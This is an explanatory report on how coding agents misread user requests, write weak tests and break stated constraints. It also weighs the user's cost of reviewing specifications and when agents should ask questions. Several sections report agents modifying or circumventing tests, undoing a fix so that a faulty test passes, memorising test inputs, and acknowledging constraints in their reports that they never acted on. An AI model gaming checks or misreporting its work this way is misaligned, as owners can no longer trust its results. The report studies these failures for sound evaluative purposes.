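A computer can't run the sentence the owner approved, so the agent has to translate it into code. It might write this test in Python:

```
addresses = [customer.address for customer in customers]
assert len(addresses) == len(set(addresses))
```

The first line collects the addresses, and the second checks that they are all different. Python treats capital and small letters as different characters, so ana@x.org and ANA@x.org count as two addresses, and records 1 and 2 pass. Changing `customer.address` to `customer.address.lower()` would correct the test.

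The weak test passes on the original table, before the agent acts. The strict ATDD rule requires a new test to fail before the work starts, so following it here would have revealed the mistake. The rule would not have helped if the table had also contained two records for exactly ana@x.org. The weak test would then have failed at first and passed once the agent merged those two, even though ANA@x.org was still in the table.

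Such mistranslations don't seem rare, since many of the tests in Ferreira and colleagues' study did not accurately reflect their scenarios at first. Software can catch some of these errors. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a workflow in which a model translates each scenario into a test. A program then checks that every scenario has a test, that the test looks for the right kind of outcome, and that it contains any value the scenario quotes. But a test that counted exact matches for "ana@x.org" and found one would satisfy all these checks, even with ANA@x.org still in the table.

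An agent can also test the wrong part of the program. In 75.3% of the failed runs in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, the agent either skipped the relevant check of what a user would experience or checked a helper or stand-in instead. For example, an internal merging routine can pass the agent's test while the live service behaves as before. At the shop, the cleaned table could be correct while the newsletter program still read an old copy of the mailing list.

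*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that the usual measures of test quality, coverage and mutation score, are poor indicators of whether model-written tests catch real faults. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and a mutation score is the share of small, deliberate faults that they detect. Stating the correct expected result is harder, and the study concludes that people still need to check it.

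### One misreading in the criteria, the code and the tests

The case-sensitive test contradicts the approved criterion, so a careful reader could find the mistake by comparing the two. But if the agent also drafted the specification from the same misreading that led to its program and tests, all three will agree, so comparing them won't show whether they match what the owner wanted.

Sion and April compare this to a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that independently developed programs still tended to fail in related ways. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models' code. Many wrong solutions that failed different tests, and so appeared to contain different mistakes, had the same underlying fault. In one problem, which depended on how values were arranged on a grid, several programs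 used only totals such as the grid's size. One model produced 11 of the 34 solutions to that problem.

A second AI can review the code, but it also needs to know what the code is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers find bugs without a specification. Each of three experiments used five short functions with one planted bug apiece, and each reviewer examined every function five times. For comparison, Zietsman ran behavior-driven development (BDD) scenarios written to expose the bugs.

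In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Claude, Anthropic's model, found all five every time. In the second, the code broke conventions in fields such as insurance and finance. Claude always found three of these bugs, found a fourth in four of five reviews, and never found the fifth, an unsuitable method of estimating interest rates.

The third experiment used four reviewers. The table shows how many of five reviews found each bug:

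| What the function handles | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identification numbers of ships | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function had swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft. Claude declared the swapped values correct in all five reviews. Gemini's success shows that a different model can help if it happens to know the convention. But no model could know from its training that this shop keeps unsubscriptions from older records.

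The scenarios caught every bug, but this was almost guaranteed because their writer knew where the bugs were. The result shows that stating the right answer is enough to catch a mistake, but it doesn't show that anyone would have thought to state it. The experiments also had no planned condition in which reviewers received a specification. The second experiment came closest by accident, because comments in the code initially stated the conventions. Zietsman noticed that Claude was comparing the code with the comments and replaced them with neutral ones. Each experiment used only five functions, and two of the four reviewers in the third were built on Anthropic models, so the detection rates are weak evidence about ordinary code.

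### Proving the wrong thing

Even a mathematical proof can be based on a misreading of the problem. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models turn programming problems into specifications in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each specification stated the conditions for a correct answer twice, once in a form suited to proofs and once in a form a computer could run on test cases. The researchers then proved for each problem that the two forms agreed.

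One of the researchers compared 300 problems with their original descriptions. In nine of them, the specification was wrong even though the theorem had been proved, because both forms contained the same mistake and therefore agreed. All nine had already passed the project's test cases and a review by language models.

The human reviewer also missed two errors, which were exposed by attempts to prove the theorems. In one, a condition read correctly, but Lean grouped it differently, so the condition rejected every answer. Proof and review therefore catch different mistakes. Nine in 300 is a low rate, but these were programming exercises with full descriptions and test cases, which a request like "Delete duplicate customers" lacks.

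### How far specifications and code disagree

Erata and colleagues measured disagreement directly. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, used the following procedure:

1. A model reads the code and writes questions about what the program does, with answers.
2. A model answers the same questions from the specification alone.
3. A separate call to the model compares the two answers.

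In their illustration, the code gives a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000, while the specification promises 20%. The main test used 15 programs from a public credit-card application, with specifications recovered from the code:

| | Answers agree | Answers conflict | Specification has no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card application, first version | 535 (59%) | 120 | 256 |
| Same application after seven revisions | 806 (88%) | 46 | 59 |
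| Public documentation for Redis, a database | 345 (58%) | 13 | 242 |

Most disagreements were gaps, and some gaps are harmless because a document needn't describe everything. The models also made mistakes, and an expert who checked 120 of their verdicts on the first version found 93 correct. On a much larger private system, agreement fell from 86% to 43% when a further step made the specification more abstract, mainly because the new version left out behaviour the old one had described. An agent that condenses an approved specification before starting work could lose criteria in the same way.

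Erata and colleagues treated the code as correct because they wanted to preserve an existing system. Doing the same for new work would be dangerous. If the program matches customers by name but the approved specification requires matching by address, revising the specification to fit the code would raise the agreement score and remove the owner's criterion. The questions could still help an owner, who can answer "What happens to two customers with the same name?" without reading the code.

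### How often agents keep stated constraints

An agent can also disregard a criterion. In the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, developers objected to broken constraints more often than to misreadings. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured agents' disregard of constraints on 358 tasks from real software projects. They added an average of about eight constraints to each task, such as changing only certain files, reproducing a bug before fixing it, or reporting which commands the agent ran. They tested ten models, each with one or both of two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands).

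The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with the Cline scaffold, satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints. It passed every item in only 19.0% of tasks. These items included checks that it followed constraints in the right order or gave priority to the right one. If it had satisfied each of eight constraints independently with a probability of 0.701, it would have satisfied all eight in about 6% of tasks (0.701⁸ ≈ 0.06). The failures therefore seem to cluster in certain tasks, although tasks with fewer than eight constraints would also raise the pass rate.

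An agent can complete a task without keeping to its constraints. Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks, but in at least 24.6% of all tasks it solved the problem and broke at least one constraint. Running only the project's tests would not have revealed these failures.

Across seven other models, agents kept constraints about dependencies most often (72.4%), and these are often simple prohibitions. They kept 56.6% of the constraints on testing, 50.1% of those on workflow, and 41.0% of those on reporting, the lowest rate. A language model labelled 38.2% of the failures as constraints the agent hadn't noticed and 21.9% as constraints it had given too little weight. These labels are guesses from the record of each run, but they suggest that clearer wording alone won't solve the problem.

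The 19.0% figure is also strict. One missing line in a report counts as much as a broken program, and a task fails even if the agent rightly sacrificed a lower-priority constraint. Models wrote the constraints, and engineers judged about 6% of a sample impossible to meet without blocking the task. Agents may meet acceptance criteria more reliably, because those concern the result, while the constraints mostly concern how an agent works.

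Other recent results are consistent with this but don't settle the rate. *Anchor* (2026), an unrelated paper despite its name, reports that agents met the hard constraints in 25.9% of trials on simulated purchasing and manufacturing tasks. It generated both the instructions and the checks from one formal specification, so a mismatch between them is unlikely to explain the failures. In the long sequences of coding requests that Cuadron and Gupta studied, one failure in seven left part of the request undone. The share ranged from 8% of failures for GPT-6.1 to 21% for Opus 4.8. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) studied the standing instructions that real projects keep in files for their agents. Agents followed these instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those that agents followed consistently and those they almost never followed.

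### When the user's wish changes

An approved criterion can also stay in force after the user no longer wants it. Suppose the owner sees that the trial run has merged a couple who share an address, and asks the agent to keep couples separate. The agent corrects the program, but the approved specification and its test still require one customer per address. The corrected program now fails the test, and the agent may make it pass by merging the couple again.

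*TDD-Agent* describes how an agent may change correct code to satisfy a faulty test, or discard a valid test to accommodate faulty code. A failing test shows that the test and the code are inconsistent, but not which of them matches what the owner wants.

*MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tests coding agents over several rounds of instructions, also found that agents have more trouble following a changed rule than a new one. The old rule probably interferes. Agents kept following rules in a project's policy file more reliably over time than rules in the user's messages. Replacing the old criterion in a file therefore seems safer than leaving it there and relying on a later message. The owner should approve the new wording before the agent changes the test, because otherwise the agent could alter any test that its program fails.

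### Running the user's examples unchanged

The surest way to avoid a weak translation is to leave less to translate. The owner could approve the three original records as the input and this table as the expected result:

| Name | Email address | Mailing list |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Silva | ana@x.org | unsubscribed |
| Ana Silva | silva.a@y.org | subscribed |

A short, fixed program would run the clean-up on the three records and compare the whole result with the approved table. The agent would have no chance to write a case-sensitive comparison, and the check would also detect a lost unsubscription.

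*From What to How* (2026) offers some support for supplying examples. When DeepSeek-R1 designed its own acceptance tests, the associated programs passed 95% of the tests that compiled. That rose to 99% when the researchers supplied either inputs and expected outputs or a description of the tests. But for most models, the extra material reduced the share of tests that compiled. This is a reason to store the examples as data instead of having a model rewrite them as code.

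The agent must not be able to edit the examples. Sion and April cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that agents often modify or circumvent tests that conflict with a specification. They also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that some agents' programs had memorised the test inputs. Such a program could return the right table for Ana Silva and fail for everyone else. Holding back a few approved examples until the final check would catch this, but leave the agent fewer examples to learn from.

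### Having a separate agent write the tests

Examples cover only particular cases, so a second agent could write further tests from the approved criteria without seeing the program. Konstantinou's experiment with five models supports this separation. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of faulty programs, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. Showing a model the description alongside the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone. Even the better tests missed about three-quarters of the faulty programs, although the study deliberately left out the easiest faults.

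Sion and April compared several test writers on 46 faults planted in three small services:

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy of the model, given only the specification | 90.6% |
| A fresh copy, given the specification first and the program later | 95.4% |
| A model from another company, given the same as the previous copy | 85.1% |

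The fresh copy in the third row detected significantly more faults than the original agent, though the two did equally well on one of the three services. The other company's model added nothing, perhaps because it was weaker at the task. Starting from the specification without the first agent's reasoning seems to have mattered more than using a different model.

Separate tests also raise false alarms. After correcting for a defect in their own testing software, Sion and April found that tests written from the specification alone would have blocked six of 15 correct programs. Most of the invalid tests required something the specification had left open. An agent could ask the user about those points instead of treating them as faults. However, if the owner has approved "same name" as a criterion, a separate agent will test for exactly that.

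### Reporting what the agent checked

"All tests passed" doesn't tell the owner which criteria the tests covered. Sion and April propose a report that lists each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, with the method used and anything left unchecked. For the shop, it might look like this:

| Approved criterion | How the agent checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No address appears twice, ignoring capitalization | Compared addresses exactly as typed | Passed |
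| Every old address still appears, ignoring capitalization | Compared the new table with the backup | Passed |
| Unsubscribed customers stay unsubscribed | Not checked | Unknown |

An owner who can't read Python can see from the first row that the test is weak, and from the third that the agent forgot a criterion. The owner still has to notice that "exactly as typed" contradicts "ignoring capitalization". Sion and April did not produce such reports in their experiment, and they say a user study is needed to learn whether the reports improve people's decisions.

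Reporting was also the weakest category in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, and agents sometimes acknowledged a constraint in their final report without having acted on it. Software should therefore fill in the report's results from the test log. This requires a record of which test checks which criterion. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey of 26 studies, found that none of the studies relying entirely on language models to generate tests reported a formal record of these links. An agent could create one by numbering each approved criterion and attaching that number to every test for it. The software could then mark any criterion without a test as "not checked", even if the agent had overlooked it.

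## How much effort does this ask of users, and when is it worth it?

Approving examples, reading specifications and checking reports take time, even when the agent understood the request from the start. A shop owner who expects a two-minute clean-up may reasonably refuse to spend ten minutes agreeing on criteria.

### Measuring the effort

Researchers usually measure users' effort by timing them, or by counting the questions they answer and the words they read. Counts are easy to collect, but one hard question can take more thought than ten easy ones, so researchers also ask people to rate their own workload. They often use NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

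A question can also burden users beyond the time it takes to answer, because they have to get back to what they were doing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites two older studies of interruptions. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task, and Mark and colleagues (2008) measured the burden of recovering from a badly timed one. Token counts measure how much text the model reads and writes, which adds expense and waiting time but doesn't take up the user's attention.

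The table below compares the four methods. The figures for tests come from Ricca and colleagues' students and Hassani and colleagues' legal specifications. Those for judged examples come from Fakhoury and colleagues' programmers, and those for restatements come from Liu, Sarkar and colleagues' spreadsheet assistant. The time for specification-first work comes from one developer's trial, described in Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025). The lengths and the token estimate come from Agarwal and colleagues. A dash means none of these studies measured it.

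| Measure | Tests and scenarios | Judged examples | Specification-first | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's time | 8 min 23 s per question with tables, 7 min 48 s without | 284 s per task with tests, 328 s without | 3.5 hours of review for part of one feature | 32 min 38 s for three tasks, 27 min 51 s with another kind of help |
| Questions or approvals | — | 2 per task | 3 in Kiro's standard workflow | — |
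| Length to read | 273 tokens per draft | — | Median of 334 to 1,286 words, depending on the tool | — |
| Workload (0–100) | — | 28.0 with tests, 45.5 without | — | No significant difference from the other kind of help |
| Interruptions | — | — | — | — |
| Model's tokens | — | — | 2 to 3 times direct prompting | — |

The methods can't be ranked from this table because the tasks differ so much. A student who answers one question about a library system has far less to do than a developer who reviews a feature. The time given for tests also excludes writing them. Restatements probably take the least effort, since one can be a single sentence, but none of these studies timed people reading one before an agent started work.

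### What specification-first work costs

The token estimate comes from the team on Reddit that couldn't prove specifications had improved its code. Its specification-first runs typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. The team didn't say how much of the extra time its developers spent reading rather than waiting for the agent.

Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees also described effort moving from implementation to planning. One complained that planning used 80% of the tokens, and another said that implementing the code was now the easiest part. People who paid for their own tokens worried most about the cost. Any savings participants reported came from less rework, not from a smaller bill.

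Several tool users found long agent-written drafts hard to read, but some tool makers said concise specifications reduced their mental load because they could read those instead of code.

Scott Logic's trial gives actual times. The developer had an app for recording go-kart data and deleted the feature that managed race circuits, about 1,000 lines of code. The developer then rebuilt it with Spec Kit in two stages and compared this with the usual method of giving the agent short prompts and testing each result:

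| | Spec Kit, first stage | Spec Kit, second stage | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's working time | 33.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Documents generated | 2,577 lines | 2,262 lines | None |
| Code generated | 689 lines | About 300 lines | About 1,000 lines |
| Developer's review and testing | 3.5 hours | About 2 hours | 24 minutes |

In the first stage, the developer spent two hours reviewing a 2,067-line plan that they may not have needed to read. One of its documents described a program module in four times as many lines as the finished module. Reviewing the rest of the first stage still took an hour and a half.

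The developer chose this feature partly because they had already built it and could describe it unambiguously. There were therefore few misreadings that a specification could have prevented, so the trial is much better evidence of how much effort the workflow takes than of how much it helps. The first stage did produce a bug (a form failed to load the list of circuits), but this was a coding mistake that a clearer specification would not have prevented.

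Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried the tools Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025. She found Kiro the simplest and warned that a realistic trial of any such tool takes a lot of time, because the user has to review and revise documents at every phase (Böckeler, 2025, *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*).

When Böckeler gave Kiro a small bug to fix, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria, according to NativeFirst's *Amazon Killed Q Developer, Built Kiro, and Told Developers*. She compared this to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut, and asked whether so much documentation gives users control or only a false sense of it. Someone reporting a bug mostly wants one behaviour to change and everything else to stay the same, which two criteria could express.

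Kiro has since added a separate workflow for bugs, so her result may not describe the current product. Sharma explains in *New spec types* that people fixing a bug often know what is broken and what must not change. Kiro's *Bug fix paradox* describes agents that respond to a bug report by rewriting three helper functions and adding dozens of tests for cases that already worked. It presents the new workflow as a way to agree on what to leave alone. Even so, a speaker who demonstrated Kiro at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair conference suggested that direct prompting may be enough for small changes.

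### Does early reading replace later work?

Eisele, in *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, argues that a vague request only postpones the cost of deciding what to build. The user pays later, by correcting the agent and judging each result. He expects total effort to follow a U-shaped curve, with too little specification leading to rework and too much taking longer than it saves. He places the lowest point around well-structured acceptance criteria or BDD scenarios, and moves it according to the task:

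- A small job for one agent needs a goal, some examples, a few criteria and a note of what is out of scope.
- Predictable work, such as converting data from one format to another, repays more detail because tests can check it automatically.
- Exploratory work repays less, because detailed criteria would rule out ideas the agent might have found.
- Work that passes from one agent to another repays more, because each agent builds on the previous one's misreadings.

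Eisele also counts the time needed to check the specification, a step he thinks most people forget. He recommends having one agent draft the specification and another look for faults, since reviewing a draft takes less time than writing one. His account is reasonable, but he offers no measurements, so the position of the lowest point is a guess.

Garg (2026), in *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*, likewise holds that the bottleneck has moved from generating code to verifying it. If so, ten minutes spent on criteria could save more than ten minutes of code review. The closest measurement comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose participants saved time by confirming an agent's work along the way, but they were checking actions rather than criteria. Among Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees, most of those who set or checked acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe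 verification as a problem. Another interviewee, however, thought verifying code still took as many hours as before.

A long specification can also make the agent's work worse. According to O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development*, models become less reliable as their input grows, and an agent that receives old plans and outdated criteria may not be able to tell which ones still apply. Shortening the specification may therefore help the agent as well as the reader.

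### A break-even rule

On average, asking the user saves time when:

chance of a misreading × catch rate × cost of rework > user's effort

The user makes the effort every time, but asking saves rework only when the agent had misread the request and the user corrects it. Suppose the agent misreads one request in four, the catch rate is 0.36 as in the earlier example, and a misreading that comes to light afterwards costs an hour (all invented values):

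0.25 × 0.36 × 60 minutes = 5.4 minutes

A three-minute check therefore saves more time than it takes, but a ten-minute review does not. With the more attentive users from the earlier example, whose catch rate was about 0.65, the saving would rise to 9.7 minutes, slightly less than the review takes.

Users rarely know how likely a misreading is, but they can use the rule to calculate how likely it would have to be for a check to break even. With the same catch rate and rework time, that probability is 3 ÷ (0.36 × 60), or about 14%, for the three-minute check and about 46% for the ten-minute review.

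If the user notices a misreading soon and nothing irreversible has happened, correcting it takes no longer than starting again. In Scott Logic's trial, building the whole feature by the usual method took 32 minutes, including the agent's time. So even if the agent had been certain to misread the request and the developer certain to catch it, preventing the mistake would have justified only about half an hour of reading. Reviewing the two Spec Kit stages took about five and a half hours.

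The rule covers only misreadings, so it undervalues methods that also reveal omissions. A scenario that reminds the shop's owner about unsubscriptions can be worth the three minutes it takes, even if the agent had understood "duplicate" correctly.

### Irreversible actions and repeated questions

If the agent deletes records from the real table and repairing the damage takes ten hours, the expected saving rises from 5.4 minutes to 54, far more than the ten minutes the review takes. The three-minute check would save time overall even if the agent misread only one request in 50, since 0.02 × 0.36 × 600 minutes is 4.3 minutes.

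Some losses can't be measured in minutes, or fall on someone else, as when Ana receives a newsletter she had cancelled. An owner might sensibly want a check in those cases even if checking takes more time on average than it saves. A check is less useful before a trial run on a copy of the table, because a mistake there only means another run.

Each repeated check saves less time than the one before. If the first check corrects 36% of misreadings, the chance that one remains falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A second check with the same catch rate saves 3.5 minutes on average and a third saves 2.2, so the third isn't worth making if each check takes three minutes. The estimate for the second check is probably too high, since an owner who overlooked "same name" once may well overlook it again.

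Frequent questions can also lead users to approve without reading, even when a question is important. If the share of misreadings they notice fell from a half to a quarter, the catch rate would fall to 0.18 and the first check would save only 2.7 minutes.

### When should an agent ask?

Users want agents to check in with them, within limits. Seven of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study disliked confirming an agent's work only at the end, and more than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to pause over ambiguous instructions. Even with a button for taking over, six of the eight didn't know when to check on the agent. But one participant would rather do a task alone than check every step.

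Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent calculate whether each question is worth asking:

net value = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of the question

The agent estimates how likely each meaning of the request is and works out how each possible answer would change what it does. Suppose the shop's agent gives "same name" a probability of 0.75 and "same address" 0.25. Matching by name now would lead to an average of 15 minutes of rework, which a reliable answer would prevent. If the question takes the owner three minutes, asking it saves a net average of 12 minutes. The break-even rule gives a smaller figure because it allows for owners who overlook the error.

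In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With the same point penalty per question, the agent asked more questions when a right answer was worth more, as in diagnosing a disease (ten points) compared with guessing an animal (one point). It still asked too many when the penalty was very high. In one such test it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Dong and colleagues chose the penalty themselves and made it the same for every question, so they didn't measure anyone's effort.

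Whether to ask first also depends on how easily the user can fix mistakes afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that compares asking now with acting and letting the user correct the result. When corrections took little effort, it often found no benefit in asking first. On simulated household tasks, where it could not rely on later corrections, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR. A language model simulated the user, and real people might give less helpful answers.

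Both methods fail when the agent is certain of the wrong meaning, because it calculates that asking has no value. Longer thinking may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned more. For irreversible actions, having the software always require a preview is therefore safer than letting the agent decide whether to ask.

The calculation changes when one person supervises several agents, because a question from one delays the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this with separate costs for notifying the person, for their time answering, for the agent's searches and for delay. An agent can also look for the answer in existing records. The chance that its next search succeeds after k failures is:

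q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

p is the chance that the records contain the answer, and α is the chance that one search finds it if they do. With invented values of 0.6 for p and 0.5 for α, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. As the odds fall, asking the user eventually becomes the better choice.

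The model also shows that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits for an answer. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question. In simulations, coordinating all the agents' questions reduced total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that each agent already knows what information it lacks, but the shop's agent doesn't know what it lacks.

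### Too many questions, or too few

Recent benchmarks penalise unnecessary questions as well as missing ones. *ClarEval* measures how many turns an agent takes to clear up a request, and *When and What to Ask* (2026) counts how often a model asks a further question after the user has settled everything. Fang and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the experiment that introduced CONTRA. These are averages over four models:

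| Who or what decides | Share of needed questions asked | Share of questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| The coding model itself | 19% | 42% |
| A second agent that reviews the decision to act | 24% | 33% |
| ClarifyGPT | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA, asking everything that passes its checks | 50% | 22% |
| CONTRA, choosing up to five questions | 38% | 45% |

On their own, the models missed four in five of the needed questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were unnecessary. A ClarifyGPT user would answer about six questions for each needed one, compared with just over two for CONTRA. As the last two rows show, choosing questions one at a time, based on earlier answers, doubled the share that were needed but missed about a quarter of the needed questions that CONTRA found.

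Agents can also adjust their questions when they know how busy the user is. *LHAW* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, different descriptions of its user. One was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The more valuable the user's time seemed, the more each question improved the result. But the agent was also told to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, and an agent that has misread "duplicate" could treat the word's meaning as a minor detail.

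### Users who are not programmers

Most of these measurements come from people who write software. For other users, several numbers in the break-even rule change. A shop owner needs longer to read a technical document and notices fewer of its errors, which makes long reviews less worthwhile. But a misreading may also be harder for the owner to fix, because they can't repair the program themselves. If the catch rate halved to 0.18 and rework meant four hours of hired help, a check would save 10.8 minutes on average, twice as much as in the original example.

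The developer in Scott Logic's trial wondered whether Spec Kit might suit people who don't write or fully understand code. But its plan contained many code snippets, which such people couldn't judge no matter how long they spent. The shop's owner could decide without reading any code whether two Ana Silvas are the same customer.

Studies of everyday topics are somewhat encouraging. Li and colleagues' participants generally found answering a model's questions less demanding than writing, and several of Zhou and colleagues' tasks needed no programming. But neither study timed people as they approved criteria for an agent's work, so it is still unknown how long a shop owner would need or how many errors they would notice.
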